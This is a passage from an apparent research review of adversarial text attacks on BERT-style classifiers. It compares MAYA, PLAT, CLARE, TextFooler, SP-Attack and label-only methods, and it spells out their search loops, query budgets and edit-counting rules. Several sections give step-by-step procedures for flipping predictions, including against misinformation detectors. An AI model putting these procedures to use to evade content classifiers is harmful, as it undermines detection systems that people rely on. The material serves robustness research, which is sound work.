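Chen, Su and Wei (2021), in *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning*, combine phrase rewriting and single-word replacement in one loop:

1. Parse the text and send every phrase of two or more words, including the whole sentence, to several paraphrasing models.
2. Discard paraphrases that add grammatical errors. From the rest, keep the one that a sentence encoder rates closest to the original.
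3. Make another set of texts by masking each word in turn.
4. Submit all the paraphrased and masked texts to the victim model. If any paraphrased text changes the prediction, return the one most similar to the original.
5. Otherwise, take the text that lowers the correct class's probability most. If it contains a paraphrase, go back to step 1 with that text.
6. If it contains a mask, fill the gap with up to ten words from a masked language model, leaving out antonyms, and submit each version. Stop if one changes the prediction. If none does, go back to step 1 with the most damaging text found so far, whether it has a new word or a new phrase.

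MAYA paraphrases text using two neural paraphrasing models and back-translation, which translates a phrase into another language and back. In a sports report, it rewrote "when they welcome the Wolf Pack to Allen Fieldhouse" as "when the Wolf Pack is welcomed to the semifinals". That single edit made the clause passive and removed the name of the venue. All the single-word attacks in the comparison failed on this text.

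Like re-scored greedy search, MAYA measures every option again after each change. To limit the number of queries, it submits one masked text per word and tries actual replacements only for the most promising word. For a 21-word sentence, one round takes at most about 50 queries if each phrase has one paraphrase.

Chen and colleagues discarded altered texts with more than 8 modifications on SST-2 and MNLI, or more than 12 on AG News. They do not define a modification, but they probably count each operation as one, since a single paraphrase can change more than 8 words. If so, the cap hardly limits how much of the text changes.

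The table shows their results on fine-tuned BERT. MNLI here is the "mismatched" test set, whose sentences come from different kinds of text than the training data.

| Attack | SST-2: success | Queries | MNLI: success | Queries | AG News: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 75.1% | 145 | 75.1% | 152 | 65.5% | 252 |
| Particle swarm | 85.6% | 5,354 | 75.8% | 4,491 | 66.2% | 15,462 |
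| TextFooler | 85.4% | 99 | 84.7% | 96 | 88.7% | 216 |
| BERT-Attack | 90.4% | 81 | 82.1% | 115 | 81.3% | 181 |
| MAYA, back-translation only | 97.8% | 72 | 90.6% | 79 | 82.6% | 249 |
| MAYA | 98.8% | 71 | 91.7% | 76 | 93.1% | 203 |

MAYA beat the best single-word attack by about 8 points on SST-2, 7 on MNLI and 4 on AG News, with a similar number of queries. On AG News, the version with only back-translation did worse than TextFooler. Adding the other two paraphrasing models supplied more candidate phrases and raised its success rate by 10.5 points, enough to beat TextFooler.

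### How much of MAYA's success comes from phrases

Chen and colleagues also restricted MAYA to one kind of target at a time on SST-2.

| What the attack may change | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 43.6% | 23 |
| Nouns | 37.1% | 41 |
| Verbs | 27.0% | 25 |
| Verb phrases | 15.8% | 9 |
| Noun phrases | 12.9% | 13 |
| Whole clauses or sentences | 12.9% | 6 |
| All phrases | 51.9% | 26 |
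| Single words only (BERT-Attack) | 90.4% | 81 |
| Words and phrases | 98.8% | 71 |

Attacks that only rewrote phrases were much weaker than attacks that only replaced words. When MAYA could do both, about two-thirds of its edits were still single-word replacements, mostly of adjectives, nouns and verbs. Phrase rewriting therefore mainly helped with sentences on which word replacement failed.

Even the gain from 90.4% to 98.8% may not come entirely from phrases. The "single words only" row is BERT-Attack, which ranks words once, whereas MAYA re-scores them after each change. Re-scoring alone raised success in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. A version of MAYA limited to single words would have separated the two effects, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

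The 51.9% for phrase edits alone may also understate their effect. MAYA keeps only the paraphrase closest to the original in meaning, which is often the one least likely to change the prediction. PLAT's results show how much a larger choice of phrases can matter.

### An agent that predicts MAYA's choice

MAYA uses most of its queries to find the most damaging edit. Chen and colleagues trained a second model, an "agent", to predict this edit without querying the victim. The agent is a BERT model that scores each possible edit together with the current text. Only the edit with the highest score goes to the victim. If that edit is a masked word, the attacker still has to try up to ten replacements.

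Chen and colleagues trained the agent by behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to imitate an expert's decisions. The expert was the back-translation version of MAYA. They first trained their own copy of the victim and ran MAYA against it. At each step, MAYA's choice served as the correct answer, but the attack continued with the agent's own choice of edit, so the agent also learned what to do after its mistakes.

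| Dataset | MAYA: success | Queries | Agent: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.8% | 71 | 94.4% | 18 |
| MNLI | 91.7% | 76 | 85.4% | 27 |
| AG News | 93.1% | 203 | 81.0% | 42 |

On SST-2, the agent needed a quarter of MAYA's queries, and its success rate was 4 points lower. On AG News, it needed about a fifth of the queries, but its success rate was 12 points lower, which put it below TextFooler. An untrained agent with random scores succeeded on 74.2% of SST-2 sentences with 31 queries. Training therefore added 20 points, but the range of available edits was enough to flip most predictions even when the agent chose poorly.

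These query counts exclude the thousands of queries used to attack the local copy, none of which go to the real victim. The attacker also needs suitable training data for that copy. Knowing the victim's architecture seems less important. On SST-2, an agent trained against BERT flipped 94.9% of RoBERTa's predictions, compared with 95.2% for one trained against RoBERTa. The gap was larger for a recurrent network, where the agent trained against BERT flipped 92.9% and one trained against that network flipped 98.0%.

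### PLAT writes a phrase to fit the gap

MAYA's paraphrasing models receive only the phrase they are rewriting, so the result may not fit the rest of the sentence. Lei and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review in which the food "has really plummeted over the past year". MAYA changed this to "has really last year was a big one for the fall". PLAT, their own attack, removes the phrase and uses a language model to fill the gap based on the surrounding words. Its version was "has also somewhat plummeted over the past year", which BERT classified as positive.

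PLAT selects phrases from the parse tree, including noun, verb, adjective and prepositional phrases as well as proper names. It limits the depth of a phrase's subtree to four levels, which excludes the longest phrases. To measure the importance of a phrase a, it replaces each of its tokens with a mask, giving the text x̃, and computes

I(a) = P(y | x) − P(y | x̃).

PLAT measures a phrase's importance with the same score used for single words, but longer phrases tend to score higher because masking them hides more evidence from the classifier. PLAT does not correct for length, so without the depth limit it would tend to pick very long phrases first.

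PLAT replaces the whole phrase with a single mask and passes the text to BART, a language model trained to restore missing passages. Unlike BERT, which predicts one token per mask, BART can fill one mask with several words, so the new phrase may be shorter than the old one or up to three tokens longer. PLAT samples 5,000 candidates for each phrase, drawing every token from the 50 that BART ranks as most probable. It discards any candidate in which BART has also changed the surrounding text.

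### The label filter

PLAT does not require a minimum sentence similarity. Instead, it checks whether a new phrase is more typical of the original class than of any other. A masked language model, fine-tuned on labelled texts from the task, estimates how probable the phrase is in each class. For a phrase b with tokens z₁ … z_m, the likelihood under class y is

L(x, b, y) = ∏ₖ P_y(zₖ | the text with b in place and zₖ masked).

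The model masks one token of the phrase at a time, predicts it from everything else, and multiplies the probabilities. PLAT then compares the original class with its strongest competitor:

R(x, b, y) = L(x, b, y) / max L(x, b, t), over all classes t ≠ y.

A candidate passes if R is at least 1. As an invented example, suppose PLAT has removed "great service" from a positive review, and the candidates are "quick service" and "slow service". The tokens of "quick service" have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.50 in positive reviews, and 0.03 and 0.50 in negative ones. R is 0.030 / 0.015 = 2, so the phrase passes. For "slow service", the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.50 in positive reviews, and 0.08 and 0.50 in negative ones. R is 0.005 / 0.040 = 0.125, so the phrase fails.

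The filter tests whether a phrase is typical of a class, but two phrases can be equally typical of positive reviews and differ in meaning. In one review, PLAT changed "Excellent food" to "I had nothing but fun". Both are praise, but the new phrase doesn't mention food.

Lei and colleagues tested the filter indirectly by training new classifiers on the altered Yelp reviews with their original labels. If the edits had changed many of the true labels, these classifiers would have learned from mislabeled examples. Classifiers trained on filtered texts reached 88.8% accuracy on unaltered reviews, compared with 87.3% without the filter. When the training data also included the original reviews, accuracy was 89.2% with the filter and 88.6% without it. The filter seems to help slightly on this test.

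PLAT also requires labelled examples of every class. Most single-word attacks need only the text and the victim model's outputs, so PLAT assumes an attacker with more data, even though it doesn't use the model's internals.

### The complete loop

PLAT puts these parts together as follows:

1. Parse the text and rank its phrases by importance.
2. Take the highest-ranked phrase, remove it from the current text and let BART generate candidates for the gap.
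3. Reject the candidates that fail the label filter. If none is left, go to the next phrase.
4. Submit the text with each remaining candidate and keep the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability.
5. Stop if the prediction has changed. Otherwise, move on to the next phrase that does not overlap with one already replaced, up to a limit of 11 rounds.

PLAT computes its importance scores from the original text, so it can waste edits, as can any attack that uses a fixed ranking. But BART generates each new phrase based on the current text, so later phrases can fit earlier changes.

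With |A| phrases to rank, the number of queries can reach

1 + |A| + 11 · 5,000,

or more than 55,000. Repeated candidates, the filter and early success make the real number lower. Lei and colleagues report only the running time, which was about 160 minutes for 100 Yelp reviews on one graphics card.

### PLAT against other attacks on BERT

Lei and colleagues tested five attacks on BERT-base, using 1,000 texts from each dataset. One of them, StyleAdv, rewrites an entire text in the style of tweets, the Bible, poetry, Shakespeare or song lyrics. They again measured perplexity with GPT-2.

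| Attack | Yelp: success | Perplexity | AG News: success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | – | 51.5 | – | 62.8 |
| TextFooler | 94.5% | 101.1 | 65.5% | 339.0 |
| CLARE | 97.3% | 65.2 | 68.0% | 97.2 |
| StyleAdv | 90.1% | 132.0 | 79.6% | 111.3 |
| MAYA | 97.0% | 78.9 | 94.2% | 168.6 |
| PLAT | 98.4% | 56.8 | 95.7% | 80.3 |

PLAT had the highest success rate and the lowest perplexity on both datasets. It also had the highest success rate on MNLI, where CLARE reached 86.2% and TextFooler 58.6%, and on QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them. On QNLI, CLARE reached 82.6% and TextFooler 57.8%.

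PLAT's texts have low perplexity, but a grammar checker found 0.33 new errors per Yelp review for PLAT and only 0.08 for CLARE. MAYA had 5.23, which is surprising because it rejects paraphrases that add errors, and its developers had measured a decrease in errors. In the examples that Lei and colleagues print, MAYA often drops the capital letters from names such as "Jupiter" and "Clinton", which the checker may have counted as errors.

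### Why the gain is large on news and small on reviews

On Yelp, TextFooler had already flipped 94.5% of the predictions, so even a perfect attack could have added only 5.5 points. Yelp reviews are long, which gives an attack that replaces single words many options. TextFooler succeeded only 58% to 66% of the time on the other three datasets, where the texts are much shorter.

The type of label probably matters too. A news item's topic depends heavily on names and technical terms, which have few synonyms. Proper names made up 27% of the phrases that PLAT replaced on AG News. In a report about Jupiter's moon Ganymede, PLAT changed "Jet Propulsion Lab" to "JPL-Caltech STOCKHOLM", and BERT's label changed from science and technology to world news. TextFooler could only replace words with near-synonyms, but PLAT could add a city and make the item look like a foreign dispatch.

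Replacing a single word can be enough to change a sentiment classifier's prediction if the attack doesn't have to preserve meaning. CLARE changed "plummeted" to "soared" in the restaurant review and "love" to "hate" in another. PLAT and CLARE have nearly equal success rates, but human readers judged that 77.1% of PLAT's edits on Yelp preserved the sentiment, compared with 49.8% of CLARE's.

Looser constraints are another explanation. TextFooler and CLARE reject candidates that lower sentence similarity too much, while PLAT and MAYA have no such threshold. PLAT was also allowed to change more of the text, and its normalised edit distance on AG News was 0.34, compared with 0.09 for CLARE.

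In the CLARE paper's ablation on AG News, removing the similarity threshold raised the success rate by only about 3 points, whereas trying 200 random tokens per gap raised it to 95.7%, the same as PLAT's. The CLARE and PLAT results are not directly comparable, because CLARE's standard version scored 11 points higher in its own paper than in Lei and colleagues' tests. They still suggest that an attack can succeed this often by adding or replacing one token at a time if it has enough candidates. The random-token version produced less fluent text, with a perplexity about twice PLAT's.

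MAYA's apparent gain over TextFooler, a single-word attack, also depends on the experiment. On AG News, MAYA's success rate was 93.1% in Chen and colleagues' tests and 94.2% in Lei and colleagues' tests. TextFooler's was 88.7% in the first and 65.5% in the second. MAYA's lead was therefore about 4 points in one paper and 29 in the other, mostly because TextFooler's result changed. Chen and colleagues ran the older attacks through software libraries, while Lei and colleagues used the code released by each attack's developers. Different constraint settings could account for much of the difference between the papers.

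The similarity threshold alone probably explains only a few points of PLAT's lead over CLARE. The full set of constraints, including those that limit the number of candidates, could explain a large part of that lead. The evidence that phrase rewriting makes successful attacks more fluent is stronger than the evidence that it makes attacks much more likely to succeed.

### Longer phrases or more candidates?

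Lei and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of phrases by replacing PLAT's phrase rewriting with TextFooler's single-word replacement on Yelp. They report that the single-word version succeeded less often. Perplexity rose from 56.8 to 92.8, and new grammatical errors per text rose from 0.33 to 0.68.

However, this swap changes two things at once. PLAT no longer replaces phrases, and it takes its candidates from a synonym table instead of a language model that uses the context. The resulting perplexity and error count are close to TextFooler's 101.1 and 0.73. A fairer test would have let BART write replacements for single words. Yelp is also a poor dataset for measuring the effect on attack success, because TextFooler does so well there.

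PLAT's success also depended on the maximum depth allowed for a phrase in the parse tree. With a limit of two levels, PLAT succeeded on only 27.4% of the reviews, compared with 98.4% for a limit of four. Phrase size may not explain the whole difference, because the lower limit also leaves fewer phrases to attack. Raising the limit from four levels to 25 increased success only to 98.7%. Letting the new phrase exceed the old one by ten tokens instead of three raised success only to 99.2%.

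The number of candidates had a much clearer effect.

| Candidates per phrase | Success on Yelp | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.8% | 55.7 |
| 50 | 83.7% | 53.6 |
| 100 | 92.2% | 54.0 |
| 500 | 97.6% | 56.0 |
| 5,000 | 98.4% | 56.8 |
| 10,000 | 98.5% | 57.3 |

With 50 candidates per phrase, the maximum that TextFooler considers per word, PLAT did worse than TextFooler's 94.5%. PLAT needed at least several hundred candidates per phrase to overtake TextFooler. The comparison is not perfectly equal, because PLAT stops after 11 rounds and TextFooler may change any number of words. But there are far more possible phrases than synonyms for a word, and most of the phrases that BART proposes will not change the prediction, so an attacker has to try many of them to find one that does.

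The extra candidates hardly affected fluency, which makes them more useful than CLARE's random tokens. The choice of language model also made little difference to the success rate, which was 98.4% with T5 and 98.7% with a fine-tuned GPT-2. These results fit those of MAYA, whose phrase-only version had very few paraphrases to choose from and succeeded on 51.9% of SST-2 sentences.

### Rewriting the whole text

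The longest possible edit is to rewrite the entire text. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) introduces an attack that does this, called S2B2-Attack. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that turns a text into a vector and the vector back into a text. The attacker adds random noise to the vector and decodes it into a new text, which usually has a different sentence structure.

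In each round, the attack decodes 20 noisy vectors, submits the texts and shifts the average noise in the direction that reduces

max{0, log P(y | x′) − max log P(t | x′)} + λ · D(x, x′), where t ranges over the wrong classes.

The first part falls to zero once a wrong class scores as high as the correct one. D measures dissimilarity between the two texts, and λ sets its weight. A larger λ kept the texts more similar but lowered the success rate. The attack runs for up to 50 rounds, or 1,000 queries.

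The table compares its results on BERT with those of a version of MAYA that can only paraphrase whole sentences, and with those of SCPN, which generates paraphrases without feedback from the victim model.

| Dataset | S2B2-Attack | Sentence-only MAYA | SCPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 81.2% | 75.2% | 63.4% |
| Yelp | 66.9% | 52.8% | 48.2% |
| IMDB | 62.2% | 54.7% | 38.2% |

Searching with the victim's probabilities clearly helped, but all three attacks did worse than MAYA and PLAT did with phrases. In Lei and colleagues' tests, the full version of MAYA reached 94.2% on AG News and 97.0% on Yelp. The victims and settings differ, but the gap of more than 40 points on Yelp is probably too large for that alone to explain. A phrase attack can find the passages that most affect the prediction and change them one by one, whereas a complete rewrite also changes many that have no effect.

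Rewriting the whole text can work on long reviews, as StyleAdv reached 90.1% on Yelp. But its output had more than twice the perplexity of PLAT's and kept almost none of the original wording.

### Phrases from large language models

Since 2024, researchers have also used large language models to write the replacements. These models can both paraphrase a passage in context and follow instructions about what to preserve, whereas PLAT needs a separate generator and filter. Much of this work targets misinformation detectors, so its results are not directly comparable with those for Yelp and AG News.

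*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) presents TREPAT, which combines free rewriting with the step-by-step search of older attacks. A language model first rephrases the text, then TREPAT splits the rephrasing into separate changes and uses beam search to decide which to apply. A simpler version submits each rephrasing whole. Splitting addresses the main weakness of whole-text paraphrase because it lets the attacker keep a phrase that helps fool the classifier and leave the rest of the original text alone.

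In *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), a language model rewrites claims subject to two similarity thresholds, 0.61 for a sentence encoder and 0.77 for BERTScore. The developers based these values on human judgements of which rewrites preserved the central idea. The model also has instructions for using the scores. If a rewrite is within 0.03 of the sentence-encoder threshold, for example, the model should keep the key phrases and overall structure and change as few tokens as possible. Unlike PLAT's filter, this method does not need labelled examples of each class.

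A language model may also change a classifier's prediction without being told to. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) examined a BERT detector that performed well on human-written news. It found that paraphrasing could shift an article's sentiment and suggested this as a possible reason for BERT's errors. If so, a rewrite can fool the classifier by changing the tone, even when the writer only wanted different wording.

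Paraphrases that aren't aimed at fooling a classifier can still change many of its predictions. In Moraffah and Liu's tests, SCPN's unguided paraphrases flipped 63.4% of BERT's predictions on AG News. An experiment therefore needs ordinary rewrites as a control. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) includes one. Three language models and a group of people tried to paraphrase statements so that a classifier changed its prediction, and the language models also rewrote statements without that aim.

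## How many edits does it take to flip a prediction, and how are they counted?

Successful attacks on BERT change anything from one word to almost the whole text. The range is this wide partly because some attacks rewrite far more than others, and partly because researchers count edits by different rules. Under some rules, a small edit can count as 23 changes.

### Counting one edit in several ways

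Lei and colleagues use a 29-word restaurant review to compare PLAT with other attacks. The review begins, "The quality of the food has really plummeted over the past year." PLAT changed "has really plummeted" to "has also somewhat plummeted".

| Counting rule | Result for this edit |
|---|---|
| Operations applied | 1 |
| Words in the phrase that PLAT rewrote | 3 |
| Word edit distance | 2 |
| Positions at which the two texts differ | 23 |

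The edit distance is two because replacing "really" with "also" and inserting "somewhat" turns the old text into the new one. The last count is high because only the first six words still line up after the insertion.

CLARE can insert and merge words, so it needs another rule. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* counts a Replace or an Insert as one changed token. A Merge counts as one if either of the two tokens survives, as when "New York" becomes "York", and as two otherwise, as when it becomes "Seattle". For a single edit, this count equals the word edit distance. Over several edits, CLARE's total can be higher than the edit distance but never lower, because the edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one text into the other. Some papers, including those on BU-SPO, don't state their counting rule clearly.

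In the same review, CLARE replaced "plummeted" with "soared", which is one operation and an edit distance of one. This edit distance is smaller than PLAT's, but the change reverses the meaning of the sentence. MAYA, apparently with a single paraphrase, turned "plummeted over the past year" into "last year was a big one for the fall", an edit distance of nine, or 31% of the review. All three attacks have the same number of operations, so that count doesn't measure how much text changed or whether the meaning was preserved.

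### Fewer operations but more changed words

Lei and colleagues report a normalised edit distance, the word edit distance divided by the length of the text. The table also shows their averages as approximate numbers of word edits for a 130-word Yelp review and a 46-word news item.

| Attack | Yelp: edit distance | Words | AG News: edit distance | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 0.07 | 9 | 0.09 | 4 |
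| TextFooler | 0.11 | 14 | 0.29 | 13 |
| PLAT | 0.17 | 22 | 0.34 | 16 |
| MAYA | 0.43 | 56 | 0.64 | 29 |
| StyleAdv | 0.96 | 125 | 0.97 | 45 |

Lei and colleagues warn that phrase attacks and word attacks are not directly comparable by edit distance, since rewriting a phrase naturally changes more words. A lower edit distance is therefore not proof of a better attack, but it does measure how much of the text an attack changed. PLAT changed nearly four times as much of a news item as CLARE did, although PLAT's average also includes harder items that CLARE failed to flip.

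The paper does not report how many operations PLAT needed, but PLAT was limited to 11 per text. TextFooler replaces one word per operation, so it needed about 14 operations on Yelp and 13 on AG News, both above PLAT's limit. CLARE changes at least one word per operation, so it needed at most about nine on Yelp and four on AG News. PLAT therefore probably used fewer operations than TextFooler, but there is no evidence that it used fewer than CLARE.

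A span edit can sometimes flip a prediction with fewer operations and fewer changed words than several smaller edits. PLAT fooled BERT on a 41-word review by replacing "Excellent food" with "I had nothing but fun", which is one operation and an edit distance of five. On the same review, TextFooler replaced nine words, and CLARE needed at least eight operations, with an edit distance of ten. But Lei and colleagues chose this review as an illustration, and in their results PLAT changed more words on average than either attack.

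Some similarity measures also depend on whether the changed words are adjacent. BLEU, a score from machine translation research, measures how many short word sequences two texts share, usually those of one to four words. Changing one word in the middle of a text breaks four four-word sequences, so six scattered changes can break 24, while six adjacent changes break only nine. This probably explains why PLAT had a higher BLEU score than TextFooler on AG News (0.58 compared with 0.52) even though it changed more words.

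### More candidates can mean fewer edits

In the version of PLAT that used TextFooler's single-word replacement, the edit distance on Yelp fell from 0.17 to 0.09, though part of this drop may be due to the different source of candidates.

PLAT also made fewer edits when it had more candidates per phrase. With 50 candidates, its edit distance on Yelp was 0.30, or about 39 words in an average review. It fell to 0.22 with 500 candidates and to 0.16 with 10,000. With more candidates, the attack is more likely to find one that strongly affects the classifier's output, so it can flip the prediction after changing fewer phrases. The real effect is probably larger than this, because with few candidates PLAT flipped mainly the easier reviews.

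Allowing longer phrases, by contrast, increased the edit distance. It rose from 0.17 to 0.22 when PLAT could rewrite phrases up to 25 levels deep in the parse tree instead of four, and by the same amount when a new phrase could be up to 15 tokens longer than the old one instead of three. Neither change raised the success rate by more than a percentage point. An attacker who wants to change few words should therefore generate many candidates for fairly short phrases, which takes more queries.

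### How success grows with each changed word

Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, measured how accuracy fell as an attack changed more words. They first made a white-box attack on a convolutional network that classified Amazon reviews of electronics as positive or negative. They turned the replacements that fooled it into general rules, such as changing "good" to "fantastic" or "small" to "tiny" before a noun, and applied these rules to a recurrent network and to DistilBERT. The table gives each model's accuracy.

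| Words changed | Convolutional network (white-box) | Recurrent network | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 89.1% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 85.9% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 88.4% |

One change left DistilBERT almost unaffected. According to the paper's text, four changes produced about as many wrong predictions as the white-box attack, but the reported results stop at three. With three changes, DistilBERT lost 4.6 points and the convolutional network lost 4.4.

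The second and third changes also each lowered DistilBERT's accuracy more than the first. The successive drops were 1.0, 1.6 and 2.0 points, compared with 2.7, 1.5 and 0.2 for the convolutional network. Singh and colleagues suggest that a transformer is less sensitive to one changed word because it represents each word using both the word itself and those around it. They did not test this explanation. The rules came from an attack on another model, which alone could explain why the first change had little effect on DistilBERT.

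The attack was also weak because its fixed rules chose words without using DistilBERT's outputs. Three changes lowered the model's accuracy by only about 5% of its original value. The experiment shows that several scattered substitutions can lower accuracy more than one does, but not how many an attacker needs to flip a prediction.

Attacks that search for damaging words often need to change only one. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) ran three attacks on BERT and found that many of the successful adversarial texts differed from the original by a single word. For each attack, the table combines the share of successes that changed one word with the overall success rate to show how many texts the attack flipped with a one-word change.

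| Attack | AG News: one word | AG News: any number | MR: one word | MR: any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 7% | 19.3% | 28% | 41.3% |
| TextFooler | 11% | 65.2% | 36% | 72.4% |
| CLARE | 33% | 84.4% | 60% | 90.0% |

Further edits raised CLARE's success rate by about 52 percentage points on AG News and 30 on MR, a dataset of film-review sentences. The gain was larger on AG News probably because a news item has more words that point to the correct class.

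On MR, about two-thirds of BAE's successful attacks changed a single word, as did about two-thirds of CLARE's. But CLARE succeeded much more often, so its single-word edits flipped more than twice as many texts as BAE's.

### How often one word is enough

The one-word figures for BAE, TextFooler and CLARE are lower bounds on how many predictions a one-word edit can flip, because each attack tries only some of the possible words and positions. Xu and colleagues measured how many predictions an attacker could flip by putting any one word from the classifier's vocabulary at any position.

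They define κ(w) as the share of correctly classified texts that the word w can flip if it replaces one word somewhere in the text. From this they calculate ρ, the classifier's robustness to single-word changes:

ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) · Σ κ(w), over all words w in the vocabulary V.

Suppose a classifier has a vocabulary of three words. If "online" can flip 50% of the texts, "terrible" 75% and "the" none, the average κ is about 42% and ρ is about 58%.

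On fine-tuned BERT, ρ was 90.9% for AG News and 83.8% for MR. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, this means that on average roughly 2,700 words could flip a given news item and 4,900 could flip a given film-review sentence. An attacker needs only one of them. The most damaging 0.1% of the vocabulary, about 30 words, could each flip around 39% of the news items and 49% of the film-review sentences. These figures include replacements regardless of meaning or grammar, even ones that reverse a sentence's meaning, such as "soared" for "plummeted", or make it ungrammatical.

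Measuring κ exactly took 197 hours on one graphics card for AG News and 115 for MR, so Xu and colleagues also developed a faster estimate. It masks each position in turn and uses the gradient there to predict how much each word in the vocabulary would lower the correct class's probability. It then tests the most promising words on the classifier and stops after a set number of consecutive failures. The estimate can miss some words that work, so it gives an upper bound on ρ.

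Their attack, SP-Attack, works in four steps:

1. Estimate κ for the whole vocabulary and keep the 50 words with the highest values.
2. Put each of these words at each position in the text, which gives 2,150 possible versions of a 43-word news item.
3. Submit versions to the victim model in random order until 50 have flipped the prediction or none is left.
4. Return the one with the best combined score for similarity and fluency.

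SP-Attack flipped 82.7% of BERT's predictions on AG News and 93.5% on MR. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the sentence-encoder similarity was above 0.8. SP-Attack had a higher success rate than the best multi-word attack in four of eight comparisons, which covered four datasets and two victim models, BERT and DistilBERT. Human readers gave SP-Attack's altered texts the original label 87% of the time on AG News and 93% on MR, compared with 82% and 83% for CLARE's.

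SP-Attack flipped at least 73% of DistilBERT's predictions on every dataset, whereas Singh and colleagues lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point when they changed one word. The datasets differ, but the choice of words is probably the main reason for the gap. Singh and colleagues used near-synonyms that had fooled another model, while SP-Attack used the words that worked best against DistilBERT itself. The number of edits an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the search and the permitted words, not just on the classifier.

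SP-Attack needs the victim classifier's gradients to estimate κ, so it is not a pure black-box attack. An attacker without gradients could try every word at every position, but this would take about 1.3 million queries for one 43-word news item. Xu and colleagues describe a scenario in which an insider calculates the most damaging words and leaks the list, which outsiders could then use with access only to the classifier's outputs.

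Xu and colleagues released the work as a preprint in January 2024 and published it in the journal *Expert Systems* in July 2025. It shows that many texts that appear to need several changes can be flipped by changing one word, but that TextFooler and CLARE fail to find these one-word solutions. It doesn't show that multi-word edits are unnecessary in black-box attacks, because these two methods, guided only by the victim's outputs, still needed several edits for most of the news items they flipped.

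### Why results from different papers cannot be combined

The CLARE paper and Lei and colleagues both tested TextFooler and CLARE against BERT-base on 1,000 Yelp reviews, but the two studies' success rates differed widely.

| | CLARE paper | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's success rate | 77.0% | 94.5% |
| CLARE's success rate | 79.7% | 97.3% |
| Victim's accuracy before the attack | 95.9% | 91.8% |
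| Length of the reviews | At most 100 tokens | No stated limit |
| Similarity check | The same 15-word window for every attack | As in each attack's released code |
| Measure of edits | Share of tokens changed | Normalised edit distance |

CLARE did slightly better than TextFooler in both Lei and colleagues' paper and the CLARE paper. But comparing TextFooler's result from the first paper with CLARE's from the second would make TextFooler look almost 15 points better.

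TextFooler's success rate was 17.5 points higher in the second paper, and CLARE's was 17.6 points higher. These similar increases suggest a cause that affected both attacks equally, such as the victim model or the reviews. The second paper's victim was less accurate, so it may have been easier to fool. Its reviews were also probably longer, which would have given each attack more words to change.

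Results for shorter texts support this explanation. On QNLI, the dataset of questions and possible answers, the limit of 100 tokens would exclude few texts. Both victim models had an accuracy of 91.4% on it, and TextFooler's success rate was 57.8% in both papers.

AG News does not fit this pattern. Its items are short, and the victim models were almost equally accurate, at 95.0% and 94.6%. Yet TextFooler's success rate was 9 points higher in the second paper, and CLARE's was 11 points lower. None of the differences the papers describe clearly explains this. Because the two success rates moved in opposite directions, no single correction could make the papers' results comparable.

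Xu and colleagues report a third pair of results for AG News, 65.2% for TextFooler and 84.4% for CLARE. Their TextFooler result is close to Lei and colleagues', but their CLARE result is 16 points higher. CLARE's lead over TextFooler is 23 points in the CLARE paper, 2.5 in Lei and colleagues' tests and 19 in Xu and colleagues'. CLARE was the stronger attack each time, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

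The number of edits is just as hard to compare. On QNLI, TextFooler's success rate and the fluency of its texts were practically the same in both papers, but the CLARE paper reports 16.9% of tokens changed and Lei and colleagues report an edit distance of 0.19. TextFooler only replaces words, so both counting rules should give about the same result. The figures probably differ because only one paper counted punctuation in the length of the text.

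Averages can be hard to compare even within one paper. When CLARE's developers removed the requirement that new tokens fit their context, the average share of changed tokens on AG News rose from 6.1% to 6.8%. But this version also flipped many more texts, and it may still have needed fewer edits on the texts that both versions flipped. Yoo and colleagues limited their averages to texts that every attack had flipped, but the CLARE paper and Lei and colleagues did not.

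## What can an attacker do with only the predicted label or very few queries?

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA* that most commercial services do not return confidence scores, that queries cost money, and that sending many similar texts can expose an attacker. Ranking words by importance doesn't work without class probabilities. With the invented review "A warm film with superb acting", a label-only attacker would get "positive" whichever of the six words they deleted, so every word would have an importance score of zero. The attacker couldn't compare candidate replacements for "superb" either, since none of them flips the prediction alone.

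### Starting from a text that is already misclassified

Most label-only attacks therefore begin on the other side of the boundary between classes:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms of the same part of speech until the prediction flips.
2. Restore the original words one at a time. Keep each restoration if the text is still misclassified, and undo it if not.
3. Exchange the remaining substitutes for words closer to the originals, again keeping only changes that leave the text misclassified.

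An attacker who sees only the predicted label can reverse the order of a score-based attack, starting with a large, scattered substitution that causes a misclassification and then shrinking it. The label is enough to check whether each smaller edit still causes a misclassification.

The table applies the procedure to the same review, with invented predictions.

| Stage | Text submitted | Prediction | Attacker's decision |
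|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | A warm movie with superb acting | positive | continue |
| | A warm movie with outstanding acting | positive | continue |
| | A warm movie with outstanding performance | positive | continue |
| | A toasty movie with outstanding performance | negative | begin restoring |
| Restoring | A toasty film with outstanding performance | negative | keep "film" |
| | A toasty film with outstanding acting | negative | keep "acting" |
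| | A toasty film with superb acting | positive | return to "outstanding" |
| | A warm film with outstanding acting | positive | return to "toasty" |
| Moving closer | A cosy film with outstanding acting | positive | reject "cosy" |
| | A balmy film with outstanding acting | negative | keep "balmy" |
| | A balmy film with excellent acting | positive | reject "excellent" |

The attacker had a successful text after four queries, but four of its six words were new. The other seven queries reduced the edit to two words. Extra queries therefore mostly make edits smaller rather than make more attacks succeed. The order in which the attacker restores the original words also matters, since restoring one word early can rule out a smaller combination that depended on its substitute.

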